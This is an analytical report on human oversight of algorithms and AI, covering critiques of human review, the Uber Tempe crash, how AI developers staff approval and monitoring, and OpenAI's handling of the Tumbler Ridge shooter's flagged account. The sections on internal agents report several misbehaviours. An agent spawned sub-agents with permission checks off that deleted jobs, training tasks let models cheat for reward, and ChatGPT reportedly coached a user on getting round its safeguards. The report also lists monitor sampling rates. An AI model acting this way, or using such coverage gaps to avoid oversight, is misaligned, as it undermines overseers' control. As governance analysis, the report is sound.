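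Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a judge who detains someone against a tool's advice may be weighing something the tool leaves out. Green notes that pretrial risk scores omit factors that judges must consider. The racial disparities are much harder to defend. Green also cites an exception from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. That fits the experiments on reviewers, in which people helped most when they were good at the task themselves.

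Green's second claim is that human oversight leads people to accept flawed tools. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, finding that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score that may not change any sentence cannot improve sentencing, so there is no reason to use it.

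The requirement also shifts blame. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators. The department disciplined a detective and his commanding officer. But the detective had not made the decision to use the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

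Green wants to replace this reliance on reviewers with institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency must justify in writing that it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses would be off limits, including facial recognition by police. For the rest, the agency considers how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
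|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must show by experiment that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing the combination first with laypeople and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm, and monitoring it after adoption. In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or a democratically accountable body must approve it before the agency can use the algorithm. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

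This would reverse the burden of proof, because regulators would presume that human oversight fails until an agency showed otherwise. It would also be slow, and a supplier's next update could make the experimental results obsolete.

Even with better reviewers, Green would still object to some tools. He thinks they are unjust no matter how accurate they are, and that competent oversight would only make them harder to oppose. This part of his argument is about what governments should be allowed to do, so experiments can't settle it.

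### Does the argument apply to private companies?

Green writes about governments but notes that much of his analysis also applies to private organisations, because many of the policies cover them too. His claim about human limits applies most easily, since working for a company doesn't make a reviewer better at spotting errors.

His claim about legitimacy applies less well to companies. A government needs public authority to act, and a promise of human review can help it gain that authority. A company can generally launch a chatbot without such a promise. The worry is stronger for high-risk systems in Europe, where human oversight will be one of the legal conditions for selling them.

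The first stage of Green's alternative would suit companies well. A developer could test its reviewers on its own system before release, and a regulator could ask for the results. The second stage has no obvious equivalent, because the public doesn't vote on OpenAI's products. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, but it doesn't let anyone outside the company reject them.

Green's preference for human decisions in doubtful cases is also impractical for a company with a million conversations a day. Its realistic choices are a monitor with reviewers, a monitor alone, or nothing. Reviewers who are unreliable at catching danger can still protect many innocent users. In the first section's example, they missed a fifth of the real cases they saw but cleared 950 of the 1,000 harmless conversations the monitor had flagged. Without them, the company would have had to act against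 the users in those 950 conversations or ignore its monitor.

### Institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute starts from the same evidence but would keep the human overseers. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he borrows from democratic theory the idea that people can sensibly trust a government partly because its institutions are built on distrust of officials. Elections and courts exist because officials may be incompetent or self-interested. Laux thinks companies and agencies should assume the same of the people who oversee AI.

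He distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can change a decision before it is made, from second-degree overseers, who correct it afterwards, for example by checking logs. Either kind may lack competence or have bad incentives, and the remedy depends on which problem they have. Training might help a recruiter who misreads a score, but it wouldn't change the incentive of an auditor whose bonus depends on a clean report.

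Laux proposes six principles for designing oversight. He developed them mainly for public institutions, but says they can still be relevant to companies. A team that reviews flagged conversations might apply them like this:

| Laux's principle | A possible application |
|---|---|
| Justification | The reviewer records why she dismissed or escalated a case |
| Periodical mandates | Team leaders serve fixed terms, and renewal depends on measured performance |
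| Collective decisions | Several people decide the gravest cases |
| Limited competence of institutions | The team applies the rules for banning users but can't rewrite them |
| Justiciability and accountability | A banned user can appeal to someone outside the team |
| Transparency | The company publishes its error rates |

These safeguards have drawbacks. If writing a justification added one minute to a five-minute review, reviewing 1,090 flags a day would take 109 hours instead of 91. Fixed terms could force out experienced people. Collective decisions help much less if everyone relies on the same misleading summary.

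Laux wrote while the AI Act was still a draft, and complained that it required effective oversight without explaining how to achieve it. The final Act still has more detail on what overseers must be able to do than on how an organisation should arrange their work. His proposal is compatible with Green's, because a company could require evidence that its reviewers are effective before launching a system and still assume afterwards that they will sometimes fail.

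### Why name a person at all?

Individual reviewers are fallible, but one reason for a company not to rely on procedures alone is that people need someone to appeal to. Suppose the man in the earlier example was writing a thriller and the company has banned him. Running the same software again would probably produce the same result. He needs a person who can hear his explanation, read the manuscript if necessary and restore his account.

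The thriller also shows why discretion is valuable. No rule can list every innocent reason for writing about violence, and a rule loose enough to allow them all would let real threats through. Green criticises reviewers but still wants decisions that need a lot of discretion to remain mainly or entirely with people.

Naming one person also makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else is dealing with a problem. But the company has to name someone with enough power to fix it. After the 2008 financial crisis, UK regulators began requiring banks to name a senior manager for each main area of responsibility. The regulators can take action against that manager if her area breaks the rules and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. She can hire staff, change procedures and stop an activity. Someone who reviews a flagged conversation usually can't do any of these things,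 so putting only the reviewer's name on a decision identifies someone to blame without giving anyone a reason to fix the system.

### The moral crumple zone

Such a reviewer can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, even if the operator had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

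One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators made serious mistakes, but a control-room light had misled them into thinking an open valve was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it.

A death in Tempe, Arizona, is a good test of the idea because the operator really was at fault. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator behind the wheel, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme.

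The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid braking for false alarms. The warning to Vasquez sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

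The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, which it attributed to a weak safety culture. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash. Its cars recorded video of the operators, but supervisors rarely checked it. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing, and noted that Herzberg was impaired and had crossed outside a crosswalk.

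Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish's idea therefore applies better to the punishment than to the finding of fault. Vasquez had a working brake pedal and neglected a clear duty, so she wasn't an innocent scapegoat. But only she was prosecuted, although the investigators also found serious failings at Uber. Punishing her could deter other operators from watching television, but it couldn't put a second operator back in the car or make supervisors look at the videos. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and put two people in each car when it resumed testing on public roads.

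### Whom managers hold responsible

Many businesses that use AI agents have no shared answer to the question of blame. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) presents an annual study by the Wharton School, a US business school, and the research firm GBK Collective. The study surveyed 1,416 leaders and employees at large US companies, according to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026). Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports what the managers and other business leaders among them said about responsibility for an agent's serious mistake:

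| Who is responsible | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| The employee using the agent | About a quarter |
| That employee's manager | About a quarter |
| The company's risk team | About a quarter |
| The AI vendor | About 10% |
| Unsure | About 10% |

Only about a tenth of managers said they were unsure, so most have an answer but disagree about what it is. Some of the disagreement may reflect differences between companies, since a bank can reasonably give its large risk team duties that a small retailer gives to a shop manager. But many managers may also have improvised their answers. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh reports in *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?* that Jeremy Korst, one of the study's leaders, told Bloomberg that when he asked senior leaders who was responsible, they most often replied that they had never thought about it.

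Most of these companies keep a person involved who can be blamed. Báo Hà Tĩnh also reports that 48% of the managers said AI could do the work but needed human approval before acting, and 35% used it only for suggestions or drafts. The other 17% let it act autonomously, with monitoring or spot checks.

Calling an AI agent an employee may confuse responsibility further. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes an experiment by Emma Wiles and colleagues in which managers checked the same flawed work after hearing that it came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or a human employee. The label made little difference to most managers. But the roughly 23% whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts caught about 16% fewer errors when told the work came from an AI employee rather than a tool. They also placed more responsibility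 on the AI and less on themselves. This result comes from a subgroup, so it needs repeating.

Entrepreneur reports that an employee at a large US retailer set up an AI agent to email customers, but its instructions contained an error. Within six hours, the agent sent over 18,000 people messages about refunds and cancellations that weren't real. The story comes from an executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software and so has an interest in such stories. If the story is accurate, the employee made the mistake, but a rule that paused the agent after 100 emails until someone had checked them would have spared nearly all of those customers. The employee's manager or the risk team would normally set that limit.

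## How do AI developers staff and document their review functions?

In their main governance documents, OpenAI and Anthropic explain in some detail who approves a new model. The documents contain much less about the people who review flags once the model is in use, such as how many there are or how often they are wrong.

Most of this documentation is recent. Anthropic published the first safety framework for highly capable models in 2023, and 11 other companies have since published their own, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI.

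### Who approves a release

OpenAI divides review among three bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's top leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions, according to the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The committee can also delay a release until the company resolves its safety concerns, as OpenAI (2025) explained in an update on its voluntary commitments.

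The specialists who assess the risk therefore can't block a release themselves, and the directors who can overrule management depend on others to tell them about a dispute.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it complies with Californian and European law. The framework adds a fourth body, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees the most serious risks for EU purposes. OpenAI also promises to record why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, and what foreseeable changes could invalidate that reasoning. Such a record could help a later reviewer spot the kind of drift that Vaughan found at NASA. But the framework gives no figures for how often leadership has rejected the advisers' recommendations or the committee has delayed a release.

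OpenAI may soon change these arrangements. It is preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) makes one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying out the policy. Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report on its models. The officer and the chief executive decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect some of Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the company.

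The board and the trust therefore usually hear about the decision after the officer and the chief executive have made it. They must approve the report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the marginal risk argument, which is that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. A company under commercial pressure could easily convince itself of this, so it makes sense to require approval from people outside management.

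The officer also interprets the policy, oversees the resources for carrying it out and receives reports that the company has broken it. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who then had to judge the risks of research he helped to lead. Someone that senior can get problems fixed, unlike the staff at JPMorgan, where managers ignored their reports of breaches. But the arrangement combines duties that banks deliberately separate.

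Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, according to Anthropic's policy history (2026). It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi (2026).

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* named three internal councils that could review and approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. In September 2025, the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, research and product teams review the remaining risk, with help from other specialists as needed, and the company's leadership then approves the release, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards. Both companies have released much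 more capable models since then, so they may have changed who decides.

### Who reviews flagged use

For models already in use, OpenAI's framework lists human review, investigations and software that detects misuse. It also outlines an incident response plan. Reports of possible incidents can come from monitors, employees, users, regulators or the press. Under the plan, staff decide whether a report describes a safety incident, how serious it is and which teams to tell. Response teams then investigate and contain the harm.

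Of the five steps in the first section, this outline covers detecting and judging a problem more clearly than deciding what to do. The framework doesn't say who can withdraw a model in an emergency or how quickly that person must respond. It also makes part of the learning step optional, because staff write up the lessons of an incident only "if needed". The full plan may be more specific, and OpenAI has separate criteria for when to tell the police about a user.

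Anthropic's Safeguards team handles misuse. The company said in 2025 that the team included specialists in policy, enforcement, data science and threat intelligence. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* states that the goal of its safeguards work is to prevent dangerous use both through the company's products and inside the company.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the 186-page report for security specialists, describes a long period in which reviewers received no biology flags from one large group of users. From May 2025 to April 2026, the software that blocks dangerous biology requests was switched off for the outside workers who give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the firms that supplied them, had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of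 what the software would have flagged, so none of it went to review.

Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. Anthropic might have found the gap sooner if it had routinely checked why so many users were producing no flags.

### Who watches internal agents

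Anthropic's August Risk Report covers a model for internal use only that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, according to thezvi.

Anthropic uses AI models to monitor records of its internal AI use after the fact. ai.rud.is lists how much of each kind the monitors check:

| Internal use | Share checked |
|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent set-ups | All |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning, where the model may use software tools | 5% |
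| Significant actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic where the model may use software tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage of software removes false alarms and leaves about 50 cases a week for people to read. The readers are researchers in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. If each case takes half an hour, the reading takes 25 hours a week, less than one full-time job. Hiring more readers would help little unless the monitors flagged more of the real problems.

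The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in traffic that it sampled at a rate of 0.2%. If the monitor picks exchanges at random, an agent would have to make about 350 of them before the monitor had an even chance of checking at least one (1 − 0.998³⁵⁰ ≈ 0.50). The monitor could still miss the problem in an exchange it checked.

Some agents ran without any monitoring. One employee, whose AI use Anthropic wasn't recording, gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

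Anthropic has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use of a model only when the model might get around its controls. The company has separate rules for alerts about its agents.

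### How staff can object

An employee may see a problem that the monitors miss, or may think the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive have made a bad decision. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches of it anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, and the options must include at least one executive who doesn't work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company must investigate promptly and protect the person who made the report from retaliation.

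The board receives a quarterly update on all such reports, including those that the investigation didn't support, so managers can't keep a complaint from the board by rejecting it. Anthropic must also show the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, so a good number of people know enough to object.

The channel covers a narrower range of problems than Martha's Rule. A nurse can call about any patient who worries her, whereas Anthropic's channel is for breaches of one policy, and an agent can do something dangerous that the policy doesn't cover. Staff can report such problems through other channels, including an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

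### Moving 150 engineers

In 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

The company began this effort in early April, so the effort wasn't a response to the security incidents the company discovered in July. The company had concluded that its models were becoming attractive to attackers and that it was using agents on a scale its existing controls couldn't handle. The results it lists are mostly technical, such as fewer accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems and a default block on outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. These changes made some failures less likely, but the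 effort doesn't seem to have added many reviewers.

The incidents occurred during evaluations, and Anthropic concedes that the work also overlooked this area, especially evaluations run by outside firms. For most evaluations, the company had run only automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident Anthropic had reported to it took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The office added that Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the same day it began its review.

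The decision to stop took less than a day, but the harmful activity had lasted about three months by the time it was stopped. The same gap appears in another case that ai.rud.is describes, in which contractors obtained a key that gave them access to unreleased models. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but one of the models had been reachable for roughly two weeks. A company that publishes only the time from discovery will appear to have stopped the harm much faster than it did.

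Anthropic's other changes rely more on procedures than on extra people. By spring 2026, it was creating simulated training tasks faster than it could vet them. Many contained flaws that let a model earn rewards by cheating, and Anthropic has found that such cheating can make models behave badly in other situations. A person had to judge each flagged task, and the backlog grew. In April, the company froze changes to the tasks for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged over 10% of the tasks and put those back only after fixing them.

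A developer can freeze or slow its own training or agents until its reviewers catch up. The company with too few reviewers in an earlier section didn't have this option, since it couldn't ask its users to stop talking.

The reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer than necessary. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should help if reviewers were too quick to assume flags were false, but won't if they were short of time.

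After the July discoveries, Anthropic also built software that detects when a model under test tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. The software blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. This resembles the default stop rule that JPMorgan lacked.

### What social networks have to disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act shows how much more a company could publish about its reviewers. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year on how they moderate content, including the number of moderators for each official EU language and the moderators' qualifications, training and support.

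Staffing figures broken down by language can show gaps that aren't visible in a total. In its first report, in 2023, the social network X listed 2,294 moderators who worked in English, 81 in German, two in Italian and one in Dutch. One person can't cover all the nights, weekends and holidays in Dutch.

The Act also requires platforms to estimate the accuracy of their automated moderation in each language. It does not require this for human moderators, but platforms must report how often they reverse a decision after a complaint. These figures give a rough idea of wrongful bans and removals but little indication of how much harmful content is missed, because few people complain about content they never saw.

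The table compares the Act with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and two accounts of Anthropic's practice: the company's own August post and the summary by ai.rud.is. "Not stated" means only that these documents don't give the information. Both companies publish other material, including a figure OpenAI has released for its police referrals.

| | Digital Services Act | OpenAI | Anthropic |
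|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Required, by language | Not stated | Not stated for reviewers |
| Qualifications | Required | Not stated | AI control researchers read internal cases |
| Hours of cover | Not required | Round the clock for security incidents | Not stated |
| Caseload | Numbers of notices, complaints and actions | Not stated | About 50 internal cases a week |
| Decision criteria | Required, in the terms of service | Risk levels for models, but only an outline of the incident plan | Not stated for individual flags |
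| Overrides | Number of decisions reversed after complaints | Not stated | Some flags wrongly dismissed, with no number |
| Time to stop | Median time to act on a notice | Not stated | Given for individual incidents |

Anthropic's figures are more revealing, partly because they include embarrassing ones such as the 0.2% sampling rate. But they mostly concern its own agents, and don't show how many people read flagged conversations from the public or how much time each reviewer has.

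Companies can reasonably object to publishing everything, because someone who knows exactly what triggers a flag can avoid triggering it. Anthropic left specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public Risk Report for a similar reason. But this doesn't justify keeping headcounts (overall or by language), caseloads or median response times secret, since these figures would be of almost no use to a user planning an attack.

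### An internal auditor for AI developers

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposes that AI companies borrow the three lines of defence from banking. He suggests that the teams that build and release models could be the first line, risk and compliance staff the second, and internal auditors the third.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argues that internal auditors could identify safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and receive concerns from whistleblowers. As in banks, the auditors would report to the board, and they wouldn't decide whether to ban a user or release a model.

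The first two benefits fit the failures at Anthropic well. An auditor who compared a list of everyone using the models with a list of what the monitors covered might have found the outside workers without biology safeguards, the unmonitored agents and the neglected evaluations. In each case a safeguard covered less than it was supposed to, and finding such gaps is ordinary audit work.

The time required is probably the weakest objection to auditing reviewers' decisions. If auditors reread one in ten of the 50 internal cases that Anthropic's researchers see each week, they would read 260 a year, which would take two or three hours a week. If reviewers had judged 10% of those cases wrongly (an invented figure), the auditors would have about 26 errors a year to learn from. Checking everything that never reached a reviewer would take far longer.

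Speed is a more serious problem. Schuett accepts that internal audit adds friction because staff have to keep records and answer questions. An audit can also be out of date before it is finished. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went through five versions between late February and early July 2026, so an auditor checking a full year would first have to work out which rules applied when. A company could reduce this problem by auditing small parts of the process continuously.

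The auditors would also depend on the company for their salaries and information. Schuett warns that senior management can capture them, and that much depends on whether individual auditors can spot a bad practice. JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion despite having internal auditors. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, and many of those who do are likely to be friends or former colleagues of the staff they would audit. If the board wants to hear bad news, letting it hire, pay and dismiss the chief auditor would help.

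AI developers have adopted parts of this model. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews and commissions an outside firm about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The outside review doesn't cover results, so Anthropic could pass it even if its monitors were missing most real problems. OpenAI promises to assess at least once a year whether its *Frontier Governance Framework* is adequate, and describes ongoing legal and compliance reviews. The framework doesn't mention an audit team that reports directly to the board.

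Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are publicly traded and already have internal auditors and board audit committees. These auditors traditionally focus on accounts, legal compliance and general business risks, and would need different skills to judge whether a monitor catches a misbehaving agent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which developers should assign responsibility for independent assurance. Meta refused to sign in 2025.

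## What happened when OpenAI's reviewers flagged a future attacker?

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then shot dead five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself, as Chiang reported in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). Eight months earlier, OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account for content about gun violence. Its staff read the conversations, and some reportedly wanted to call the Canadian police. The company banned the account but didn't tell the police.

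OpenAI has confirmed the outline of these events in public statements and a letter to Canadian ministers. The Wall Street Journal reported the internal arguments, citing people familiar with them. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* and Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* summarise its reporting. The most serious claims come from the people suing OpenAI, and no court has tested them.

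| Step | OpenAI says | The Wall Street Journal reported | Plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | It flagged the account in June 2025 | The user described gun violence over several days | The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" |
| Judge | Human review found no credible and imminent planning | About a dozen staff discussed the account, and some saw signs of real violence | The investigations team found a credible threat |
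| Decide | The case fell below its threshold for telling the police | Some staff urged a call to the police, and leaders decided against it | The global affairs team overruled the investigators |
| Act | It banned the account but didn't notice a second one | OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack | One phone call could have prevented the attack |
| Learn | It would refer the same account today | Investigators had pushed for far more referrals | The company's protections were inadequate |

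### Who made the decision

The monitor caught the first account and people read what it had flagged, so the dispute is mainly about the judgment and decision that followed. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes complaints filed in September. They allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team recommended alerting Canada's national police force, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled it. One complaint alleges that Chris Lehane, who leads global affairs, or someone under him made the decision, and that chief executive Sam Altman ratified it. The complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but doesn't know it first-hand.

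Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations plays no part in these decisions. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't say who made the decision or deny that the investigators recommended a referral.

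Brian Fishman, who heads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told a British public inquiry that experts on the legal team make such judgment calls, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. This is weak evidence, because HeadTopics is a news aggregator and its summary puts the shooting in the wrong month. But it fits Mint's account of a meeting in summer 2025, where staff from several departments used about ten cases to work out when OpenAI should call the police. The company was then referring about 15 to 30 cases a year. The investigators wanted to refer far more, while the lawyers argued for more privacy, reportedly echoing Altman's views.

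If that account is right, the disagreement extended beyond one user. The investigators had a lower threshold than the people who could overrule them, so the company would have kept rejecting some of their recommendations whoever had the final say.

### "Credible" and "imminent"

News reports differ on the wording of the test that the account did not meet. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* quotes the company as having found no "credible or imminent planning", which means it found neither. WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, an Associated Press story, gives the phrase as "credible and imminent planning". On that wording, OpenAI could have thought the threat credible and still not called the police, because nothing suggested that an attack was close.

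If OpenAI found the threat neither credible nor imminent, it disagreed with its investigators about what the conversations meant. If it found the threat credible but not imminent, the company and its investigators could both have judged the user correctly, and the outcome resulted from the rule requiring imminence. The attack came eight months after the flag, so a strict test of imminence might well have excluded her even if she had been serious from the start. She may also have had no plan at all in June.

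### The second account

Banning a user doesn't make them less dangerous, and the company can no longer monitor them unless it recognises them when they return. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who opened new accounts, but it missed Van Rootselaar's second account. The company found that account only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police.

Her return on a second account gave OpenAI's monitors another chance to notice her, but it isn't clear whether that account ever triggered a flag. The magazine Mother Jones reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, that ChatGPT had advised her on getting round its safeguards to obtain information about violent scenarios. If so, some of her messages may have looked more innocent than they were.

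According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers say that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. They also say that average use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. The first period includes the June ban, so it is unclear which account these figures describe. The Associated Press story reports that, according to authorities, she used ChatGPT for months to plot the attack. Both claims could be true if she planned it without naming the school.

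### What OpenAI changed

Shortly after the ban, OpenAI faced pressure not to monitor or report its users. In August 2025, it disclosed that it might refer a case to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Al-Sibai, writing for the technology site Futurism, described users' anger that the company was scanning their conversations and might report them.

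OpenAI told Canadian ministers in a letter on 26 February 2026 that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to treat the risk as imminent. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds that trigger automated flags. In April, OpenAI added that mental health and behavioural experts help it assess difficult cases.

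These changes address real weaknesses. Experts may help with judgment, the looser test changes the decision, and a known contact at the RCMP could save time once the company decides to call. But neither the published account of the letter nor the April statement describes a way for an investigator to appeal if someone overrules her. A nurse who is overruled can use Martha's Rule to call another team.

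In the letter, OpenAI said it had improved its referral criteria "several months ago", which must mean before the attack on 10 February. It also said that it would refer the June account under its current criteria. So OpenAI may have adopted a looser test that this account met while Van Rootselaar was still alive, without applying it to people it had already banned. The company hadn't answered Global News's questions about when the changes took effect. A company that lowers its threshold should review the recent cases it decided not to refer, starting with those where its staff disagreed.

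British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national minimum standard for reporting threats, so that companies no longer set the threshold themselves. Canadian privacy law doesn't require private companies to report troubling behaviour to the police. In December, a group of 21 US prosecutors complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. But OpenAI's April statement says "we notify law enforcement" when a risk is imminent and credible.

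### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI reported more than 200 police referrals for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would make more than 800 in a year, at least about 27 times the 15 to 30 that Mint reports for the earlier period. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't say how many conversations the referrals came from, which countries received them or how many led to arrests.

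Without these figures, the same total could come from a very good process or a very bad one. Imagine two companies that each refer 200 users:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Genuine threats among them | 120 | 400 |
| Genuine threats referred | 110 | 20 |
| Genuine threats missed | 10 | 380 |
| Harmless users referred | 90 | 180 |

Company A misses 8% of the real threats its reviewers see, and Company B misses 95%. Even complete arrest figures wouldn't fully distinguish the two companies, because a user who calms down after a police visit may look exactly like one who was never dangerous.

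OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and cites two news reports. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to keep away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The arrest alone doesn't establish whether the referral saved a child's life or put an innocent man in jail.

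OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including these numbers. It already publishes detailed counts of some other reports. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports to a US clearing house in the first half of 2026.

### The lawsuits

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April 2026, and 30 people who were at the school followed in September. British Columbia announced its own suit on 21 September. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province claims OpenAI's leadership rejected its review team's advice to contact the RCMP. The province sued in California because the company made that decision in the United States.

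OpenAI wants the cases heard in British Columbia, arguing that they concern the province's policing, mental health treatment, firearms rules and schools (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The individual plaintiffs reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California.

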